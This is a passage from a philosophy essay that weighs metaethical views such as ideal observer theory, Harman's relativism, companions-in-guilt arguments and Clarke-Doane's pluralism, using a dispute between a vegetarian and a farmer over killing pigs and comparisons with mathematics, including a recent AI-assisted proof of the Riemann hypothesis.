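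An observer who knew exactly what it is like to be a sow in a crate would probably disapprove of the crate. Killing a contented pig painlessly is harder to judge, because the verdict depends on what counts as a "normal" observer. Most people care more about their own species. If Firth's observer shares that preference, he may side with the farmer. If Firth removes it as a bias, he assumes Singer's view in advance. Two observers could also know everything and still react differently, in which case the theory gives no single answer.

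The philosopher John McDowell compared values to colours. Roughly, a thing is red if it would look red to people with normal sight in normal light. A tomato is therefore still red in the dark, and a white wall that looks red under a red lamp is still white. Colours depend on how people see, but any one person can be mistaken about them. An act's wrongness may likewise depend on human responses without depending on what any particular person thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls views of this kind "sophisticated subjectivism".

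McDowell himself pointed out a difference between colours and values. A red thing merely causes people to see red, but a wrong act is supposed to *merit* disapproval. For colours, what most people see largely determines what counts as normal sight. If ethics worked the same way, the farmer could settle the argument by pointing out that most people see nothing wrong in slaughter. But if the question is whether slaughter merits disapproval, answering it requires moral judgement, and the vegetarian's and the farmer's moral judgements already differ. McDowell accepts this circularity because he doesn't think anyone can explain values from a point of view outside them.

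### Harman's frames of reference

Gilbert Harman, who argued that wrongness explains none of our observations, did not conclude that moral claims are all false. He became a relativist, and took his model from physics. Before Einstein, people assumed that an object simply had a certain mass. According to the theory of relativity, as Harman described it, an object has one mass relative to one frame of reference and a different mass relative to another. An object with a mass of 1 kilogram when at rest has a mass of

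1 ÷ √(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25 kilograms

relative to an observer it passes at 60 per cent of the speed of light. Neither figure is the true one. Harman thought that "killing pigs is wrong" is similarly incomplete until we add a moral framework, meaning roughly a set of values and principles. It can be true relative to the vegetarian's framework and false relative to the farmer's, and no framework is more correct than the others.

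The comparison with mass makes moral relativism look respectable, because physicists who accept that mass is relative have not given up on facts. But the formula lets each observer calculate the mass that the other measures, which leaves them nothing to argue about. The vegetarian and the farmer can work out each other's verdicts just as easily, and they will still want different things to happen to the pig. Also, most physicists today use "mass" to mean an object's mass at rest, which is the same for all observers. Harman thinks that ethics has no equivalent quantity.

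*A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* distinguishes appraiser relativism, on which an act's moral status depends on the framework of whoever judges it, from agent relativism, on which it depends on the person who acts. Suppose two men kill pigs in the same way, but only one of them could ever come to care about pigs. An agent relativist could say that only that man acts wrongly. Street's verdict on Caligula is similar, since on her view Caligula's reasons depend on his values, not ours.

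All these views allow for moral truth of some kind, but they keep different parts of the comparison with the earth.

| View | Who can be mistaken? | What would progress be? | One answer for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Anyone who misjudges what people would choose under fair conditions | Rules closer to the ones they would choose | For everyone who accepts the conditions as fair |
| Scanlon | Anyone who misjudges which objections are reasonable, even a whole society | Noticing objections that people had ignored | Yes, if there is one truth about reasons |
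| Korsgaard | Anyone who fails to see what agency commits them to | Seeing more of those commitments | Yes, for every agent |
| Street | Anyone, but only by the standard of their own values | Fewer factual errors and conflicts among one's values | No, unless people's values happen to lead to the same place |
| Firth | Anyone whose reaction differs from an ideal observer's | More knowledge and less bias | Only if all ideal observers react alike |
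| McDowell | Anyone who fails to respond as an act merits | A better-trained sensibility | Perhaps, for creatures with a human sensibility |
| Harman | Anyone who misapplies a framework or has the facts wrong | Improvement by the standards of a framework | No |

### Do disputes vanish?

Harman's view faces Moore's objection to crude subjectivism, because it implies that the vegetarian and the farmer may both be right about pigs even though they seem to contradict each other. *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response* reports related problems that the philosopher Robert Streiffer collected. Suppose the vegetarian says that killing pigs is wrong, and a friend replies, "That's true, it is wrong". The friend seems to have said the same thing twice, but according to Harman's kind of relativism, she has said first that killing pigs is wrong by the vegetarian's standards and then that it is wrong by her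 own.

David Wong, another relativist, thinks this sounds odd because people mostly talk to others from their own culture, who share their standards, and so overlook the rare cases in which standards differ. Streiffer answers that the disputes relativists want to explain are not rare or distant. Wong's own examples include abortion, welfare and taxes, which members of the same family argue about.

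Streiffer adds that if "wrong" worked as relativists say, one clear case should be enough to change our minds. Most people who see the words "Dogs dogs fight fight" are sure they can't be a sentence until someone explains that dogs that other dogs fight also fight. But in the experiments by Sousa and colleagues, fewer people insisted that only one judge was correct when the other was an alien than when he was human, and in Pölzler and Wright's study most answers were not realist. So ordinary speakers are less united against relativism than Streiffer's argument requires.

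Relativists can say that the vegetarian and the farmer contradict each other if they share a framework and one of them has misapplied it. This may cover many arguments about factory farms, since most people on both sides object to needless cruelty. When people's frameworks differ, relativists can borrow Stevenson's idea and say that the two clash in attitude, even though both speak truly. Harman suggested something similar, proposing that a relativist might write "WRONG" in capitals to express her own opposition to an act, whatever framework other people accept. This is a strange remedy, because most people would say they already mean that by "wrong" in lowercase.

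A newer version, assessor relativism, tries to preserve the contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that the vegetarian and the farmer affirm and deny the same claim, but that the claim's truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. Anyone who listens to them must therefore conclude that at most one of them is right. Each can correctly call the other mistaken, because each assesses the claim by their own standards. John Hampden and Alfred Russel Wallace also called each other mistaken about the water in the Old Bedford Canal, but only Wallace was correct.

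## Is mathematics a better comparison than the shape of the earth?

Wallace was right about the canal because the water curved, and anyone could check by looking through his telescope. Many realists, especially non-naturalists, do not expect to be able to check moral claims by observation. They compare ethics instead with philosophy, the theory of evidence and mathematics, where nobody can observe the facts either.

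### Companions in guilt

Mackie foresaw this reply. He wrote in 1977 that the best move for his opponents was "to look for companions in guilt", meaning respectable subjects that his arguments against moral facts would also count against. Cowie and Rowland's *Introduction* to a collection on companions-in-guilt arguments gives the age of the earth as a simple example. Scientists put it at about 4.5 billion years, while young-earth creationists put it closer to 6,000 and show little sign of changing their minds. The earth still has an age, so lasting disagreement about a question doesn't show that there is no fact about the answer.

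A reply of this kind must show that the argument against moral facts also applies to the other field, and that denying the facts there would be unacceptable. Rachels's flat-earth example does both, but only against the simple argument that disagreement shows there are no facts. Mackie's own argument does not extend to the age of the earth, because he attributed scientific disputes to poor evidence and moral ones to different ways of life. To answer him, realists need a field whose disputes are more like moral ones.

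Shafer-Landau proposes comparing moral questions with philosophical ones. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an action can be both free and determined by earlier causes, and about whether there are numbers outside space and time. If such disagreement ruled out facts, he writes, "the whole of philosophy must be demoted" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He finds that implausible because such actions and numbers either exist or don't.

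An opponent can accept this result, as Leiter largely does, but that is harder when the opponent's own argument belongs to the demoted field. Sampson makes this point in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* against conciliationists, who think we should suspend judgement about many disputed moral questions. Philosophers also dispute conciliationism, so by its own standard nobody should currently believe it.

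Conciliationists have answered in three ways. Tomas Bogardus says that their view is obvious, so people who deny it do not count as peers on the question. Adam Elga says that the view should not apply to itself. David Christensen concedes that he should not be confident of conciliationism, but points out that it may still be true, because evidence is sometimes misleading. Sampson replies that the first two defences depend on further claims that other philosophers dispute.

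Christensen's answer shows that the realist gains little. A vegetarian who learns that conciliationism is in doubt loses one reason to suspend judgement about killing pigs, but she learns nothing about whether killing them is wrong. The charge of self-defeat also works less well against Mackie, who did not say that every disputed question lacks a true answer. Philosophers' opinions about realism probably depend less on where they grew up than most people's opinions about monogamy do, so his explanation of moral disagreement need not apply to disagreement about his own view.

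In *Against overgeneralisation objections to the argument from moral disagreement*, Pölzler (2020) concludes that realists have exaggerated the charge that this argument proves too much. In a related paper, *Moral Disagreement, Anti-Realism, and the Worry about Overgeneralization*, he thinks that the comparison with other fields "very likely fails" and that the charge of self-defeat is more likely than not to fail. He is responding to realists who bring the charge against the argument as an inference to the best explanation of moral disagreement. Such an inference extends to physics or history only if the same explanation fits the disagreements there, and Pölzler notes that researchers have not sufficiently investigated the empirical questions this raises.

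Philosophy is a closer match for ethics than physics is, but the two may still differ in relevant ways. Tersman (2014), in *Disagreement*, argues that disputes in ethics and in the theory of knowledge could justify different conclusions even if they were equally deep. For example, the philosopher William Alston suggested that philosophers who argue about when a belief is "justified" often just mean different things by the word. It is harder to accept that a vegetarian and a farmer mean different things by "wrong" and have nothing to argue about.

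### What the flat-earther ought to believe

Suppose a flat-earther watches the sun stay up all night in Antarctica and then adds a light-bending dome to his theory. He has ignored what the evidence gives him reason to believe, though he has broken no law of physics and need not have contradicted himself. The evidence seems to give him that reason even if he would much rather keep his friends in the flat-earth movement.

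A flat-earther and an astronomer may have seen exactly the same things and still disagree, because they have different standards for what counts as a good explanation. This makes their dispute look more like a moral one. Yet few people conclude that there is no fact about which of them is reasoning badly.

The American philosopher Terence Cuneo built an argument for moral realism on this parallel in *The Normative Web* (2007). The part of it directed at error theorists runs roughly as follows:

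1. Error theorists reject moral facts because such facts would give people reasons to act whatever they happened to want, and no fact could do that.
2. Facts about evidence give people reasons to believe things whatever they happen to want.
3. So if the error theorists' objection is sound, nobody has any reason to believe anything.
4. But people do have reasons to believe things.
5. So the objection is unsound.

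The fourth step is hard for an error theorist to deny, because denying it means there is no reason to believe the error theory. Cuneo remarks that Mackie himself "believed in the power of argument and reason".

Some error theorists deny that there are reasons for belief. Bart Streumer holds that there are no reasons of any kind, and that nobody, himself included, can really believe this. His position is strange but consistent, since a theory can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it. Cowie and Rowland point out that anyone who finds the case against moral facts strong enough can reverse a companions-in-guilt argument and reject the companion too.

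Expressivists have an easier reply. Parfit argued that if there are no truths about what it is rational to believe, then it could not be rational to believe anything, including expressivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he moves from a theory about what judgements of rationality are to a judgement about what is rational. An expressivist can sincerely call the flat-earther irrational while holding that this judgement expresses her commitment to certain standards of evidence.

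A more damaging reply rejects the second step, on the grounds that norms of belief have a built-in aim that moral norms lack. To believe something is to take it to be true, so anyone who has beliefs is already trying to get things right, and the way to do that is to follow the evidence. The flat-earther therefore fails at something he is trying to do, and so does a farmer who believes, against the evidence, that pigs feel no pain. But if the farmer knows exactly what pigs feel and kills them anyway, it is not clear that he has failed at anything he was trying to do.

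An example from Sarah McGrath supports this difference, though she used it for another purpose. She says that facts about what will happen settle what to expect. Someone who knows that the sun will not set tonight can hardly still wonder whether to expect a sunset. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, answers that even these facts do not automatically settle what to expect, because a person may doubt the rules of logic that lead from evidence to conclusion. Such doubts are possible but rare and peculiar, whereas people often know that an act will hurt an animal and still wonder whether to do it.

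If the disputed steps in Korsgaard's argument from agency succeed, action has a built-in aim too, and the contrast with belief disappears. Cuneo can also say that the flat-earther would have reason to accept the evidence even if he stopped caring about the truth. An error theorist who appeals to the aim of belief has to deny this. She can still say that the flat-earther believes badly, much as a chess player who moves a rook diagonally plays badly. Most people would find this claim easier to accept than the claim that nobody has any reason to believe the earth is round.

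### What proof settles

The comparison with mathematics is much older. The English philosopher Samuel Clarke wrote in the early eighteenth century that denying we should save an innocent man's life when we can is like denying that a square has twice the area of a triangle of equal base and height. The comparison appeals to non-naturalists because numbers, like moral facts as they understand them, leave no physical traces. Scanlon says that we discover truths about reasons, like truths of mathematics, "simply by thinking about these subjects in the right way".

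James Rachels, whose textbook made the flat-earth comparison familiar, did not think the comparison with mathematics helped. In a passage that Clarke-Doane (2014) quotes in *Moral Epistemology*, he wrote that "in mathematics there are proofs", but that such familiar methods give us no access to moral facts.

A recent example shows how much proofs can settle. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about how the prime numbers are distributed, and it remained unproved for more than 160 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs, and that independent mathematicians used several checking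 programs to confirm every step. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Someone who dislikes the conclusion cannot avoid it by adding an assumption, as a flat-earther might add a dome.

A vegetarian can construct proofs too. She can start from the premises that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a small benefit and that producing bacon on factory farms does this, and conclude that producing bacon this way is wrong. The farmer can accept that the conclusion follows from the premises but reject one of them.

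Mathematicians also start from premises they do not prove, called axioms, and not all of these are obvious. Clarke-Doane, in *Objectivity in Ethics and Mathematics*, gives the example of the axiom of infinity, the claim that there is an infinite set. The mathematician John Mayberry thought that it had "scarcely any claim to self-evidence at all". Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell said that people accept an axiom largely because it implies nearly certain results and nothing that is probably false. This is close to reflective equilibrium, so Rachels's contrast is less sharp than it looks.

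Mathematics still differs from ethics in two ways. Nearly all mathematicians work from much the same axioms and can find out which results depend on which axioms, whereas utilitarians and Kantians disagree about basic principles. And scientists use mathematics to explain what they observe, but, as Harman noted, they never seem to need moral principles for that. Clarke-Doane denies that this gives mathematical beliefs better empirical support than moral ones, and the question is still disputed. Philosophers have also long been puzzled by how people could know about numbers if numbers have no effects, so comparing ethics to mathematics may leave the moral realist with both moral and mathematical knowledge to explain.

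### Parallel lines and infinite sets

Mathematicians can disagree about the axioms themselves. Euclid's parallel postulate, in one common form, is that through any point not on a given straight line there is exactly one straight line that never meets the given one. Mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to prove this from Euclid's other axioms.

A drawing shows why mathematicians could not prove the parallel postulate from Euclid's other axioms. Suppose we draw a circle, ignore everything outside it, and count each straight line across the inside as a complete "line". For any such line and any point inside the circle that is not on it, many lines through the point reach the edge without meeting the first. If we measure distances and angles in a suitable way, with the edge infinitely far off, all of Euclid's other axioms hold inside the circle, so they cannot imply the parallel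 postulate. This geometry, known as hyperbolic geometry, is made of Euclidean parts, so it can contain a contradiction only if Euclid's geometry does.

Physicists can investigate whether the parallel postulate is true of physical space. In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane calls the question misconceived when it is asked about pure mathematics. The postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones, so anyone who asked which answer was really right would learn only which kind of line they had been talking about.

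The continuum hypothesis is a harder case. It concerns the sizes of infinite collections, which mathematicians compare by pairing off their members. For instance, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number pairs with its double. In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor proved that nobody can pair the whole numbers with all the points on a line. Given any list of infinite decimals between 0 and 1, we can construct a new decimal, using only 4s and 5s, that differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second number in its second digit, and so on. The new decimal is not on the list, so no list can include every decimal, and the points on a line outnumber the whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis says that no collection of those points is larger than the collection of whole numbers but smaller than the collection of all the points.

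Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot disprove the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either. With the Riemann hypothesis, someone still had to find a proof, but no person or machine will prove the continuum hypothesis from the standard axioms unless the axioms are inconsistent. Anyone who wants an answer has to argue for a new axiom, and mathematicians do not agree on one.

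Some set theorists doubt that there is a single answer to whether the continuum hypothesis is true. Joel David Hamkins thinks that his colleagues should accept many different universes of sets as fully real, as geometers accepted different geometries. The hypothesis would then be true in some of these universes and false in others. Clarke-Doane calls this kind of view pluralism and argues for it on the grounds that people could easily have adopted other consistent axioms. If there were only one universe of sets, they could easily have had false beliefs about it and never found out. But if every consistent theory is true of some universe, whatever consistent beliefs they adopted would have been true. Nobody can defend beliefs about the earth in this way, because there is only one earth.

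### What to do with the pig

Suppose ethics is like geometry, and every consistent moral theory is true of its own property. Killing a contented pig painlessly may then be "wrong-by-rights", as Regan's theory implies, without being "wrong-for-suffering", as Singer's theory may allow. In geometry there would be nothing left to settle, but a farmer would still have to decide whether to kill the pig.

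| Question | A pluralist's answer | What is left to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Does exactly one parallel line pass through the point? | Yes for Euclidean lines, no for hyperbolic ones | Which lines we are talking about |
| Is there an infinite size between the whole numbers and the points on a line? | Yes in some universes of sets, no in others | Which sets we are talking about |
| Is it wrong to kill the pig? | Wrong-by-rights, but not wrong-for-suffering | Whether to kill it |

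The farmer cannot kill the pig in one sense and spare it in the other. Clarke-Doane concludes that questions about what to do are more objective than questions about sets, because we must settle on one answer, but that no fact determines which. He finds the same gap between facts and decisions in Moral Twin Earth.

In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Eklund (2020) doubts that the argument shows so much. Having to give one answer does not make any answer correct independently of what we think. A diner who can afford only one dish has to choose between sushi and steak, but nobody infers that one is objectively more delicious.

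Rival properties are also easy to invent. Eklund defines one that belongs to every act you ought to do except helping someone across the street on a Thursday. The existence of this property gives nobody a reason not to help on a Thursday. If Clarke-Doane's argument depends on rivals, they must have as good a claim to guide people as the property we call wrongness, and a realist can say that none do. Clarke-Doane replies that the argument does not depend on rivals. He says that to decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but not that helping would be good. McGrath can largely agree. She suggests that when we deliberate, we may consider only the underlying reasons, such as the child's danger, and that moral theories may explain why the things to do are the things to do.

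Eklund thinks a problem remains, but only for what he calls the *ardent realist*, who wants more than mind-independent moral truths. He imagines that a powerful group gave the word "right" its meaning, choosing a property that they would benefit from having everyone else promote. Suppose landowners had made the word stand for whatever keeps farms profitable. There would be mind-independent facts about what was "right", and the vegetarian could know them all and see no reason to be guided by them. The ardent realist wants to say that some words are the correct ones to live by. But if we ask which words we *ought* to use, we are already using one of them, and people with a rival to "ought" could ask the same question in their own terms and get a different answer.

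Pluralism therefore does not refute moral realism, which requires only that some moral claims be true whatever anyone thinks. If anything, it provides too many such truths. It shifts the question from what is true to what to do, which is what the vegetarian and the farmer were arguing about all along. If no fact can settle that question, there are still moral facts, but realists lose much of their reason for wanting them, which was to show that one side is mistaken. A realist can avoid this by insisting that only one moral property has authority over what we do, but she then has to explain how people could have found out which one it is. Pluralism was attractive because it made such an explanation unnecessary.

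### Settled and open questions

Both geography and mathematics contain settled questions and open ones, and it matters which kind a realist has in mind. *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (Clarke-Doane, 2024) quotes G. E. Moore comparing people who disagreed with him about ethics to a man who adds 5, 7 and 9 and gets 34, because he first added 5 and 7 and got 25. Moore treats ethics here as a subject in which the right answer is already available and his opponents have made a mistake. Comparing moral questions to the shape of the earth also presents ethics this way.

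Comparing ethics with an unsolved problem suggests there may be an answer, without implying that anyone has it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, likens ethics to open questions in physics and "unresolved problems in mathematics". A realist can also use both comparisons, treating the wrongness of slavery as settled, like the shape of the earth, and the question of whether it is wrong to kill a well-kept pig as open. This fits Parfit's view that secular ethics is still young.

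But mathematical questions can be open in different ways. Before November 2026 nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, but mathematicians agreed that a proof from the usual axioms would settle it. Meanwhile, they proved many results that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". They disagree about what would settle the continuum hypothesis. The dispute over killing animals is more like the continuum hypothesis, since Singer and Regan could agree on everything that follows from each other's principles and still have no agreed way to choose between those principles.

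People also behave differently when a moral question is open. Clarke-Doane suggests that if those who argue about morality were only seeking the truth, we might expect them all to be agnostic, as careful people are when the evidence runs out. But most hold firm opinions, which he takes as a hint that they are really disagreeing about what to do. A realist can instead explain the firm opinions by saying that people can seldom put off moral decisions. A mathematician can leave a conjecture undecided for a whole career, but a farmer whose pigs are ready for slaughter has to sell them or keep feeding them, whether or not he has made up his mind about killing them.
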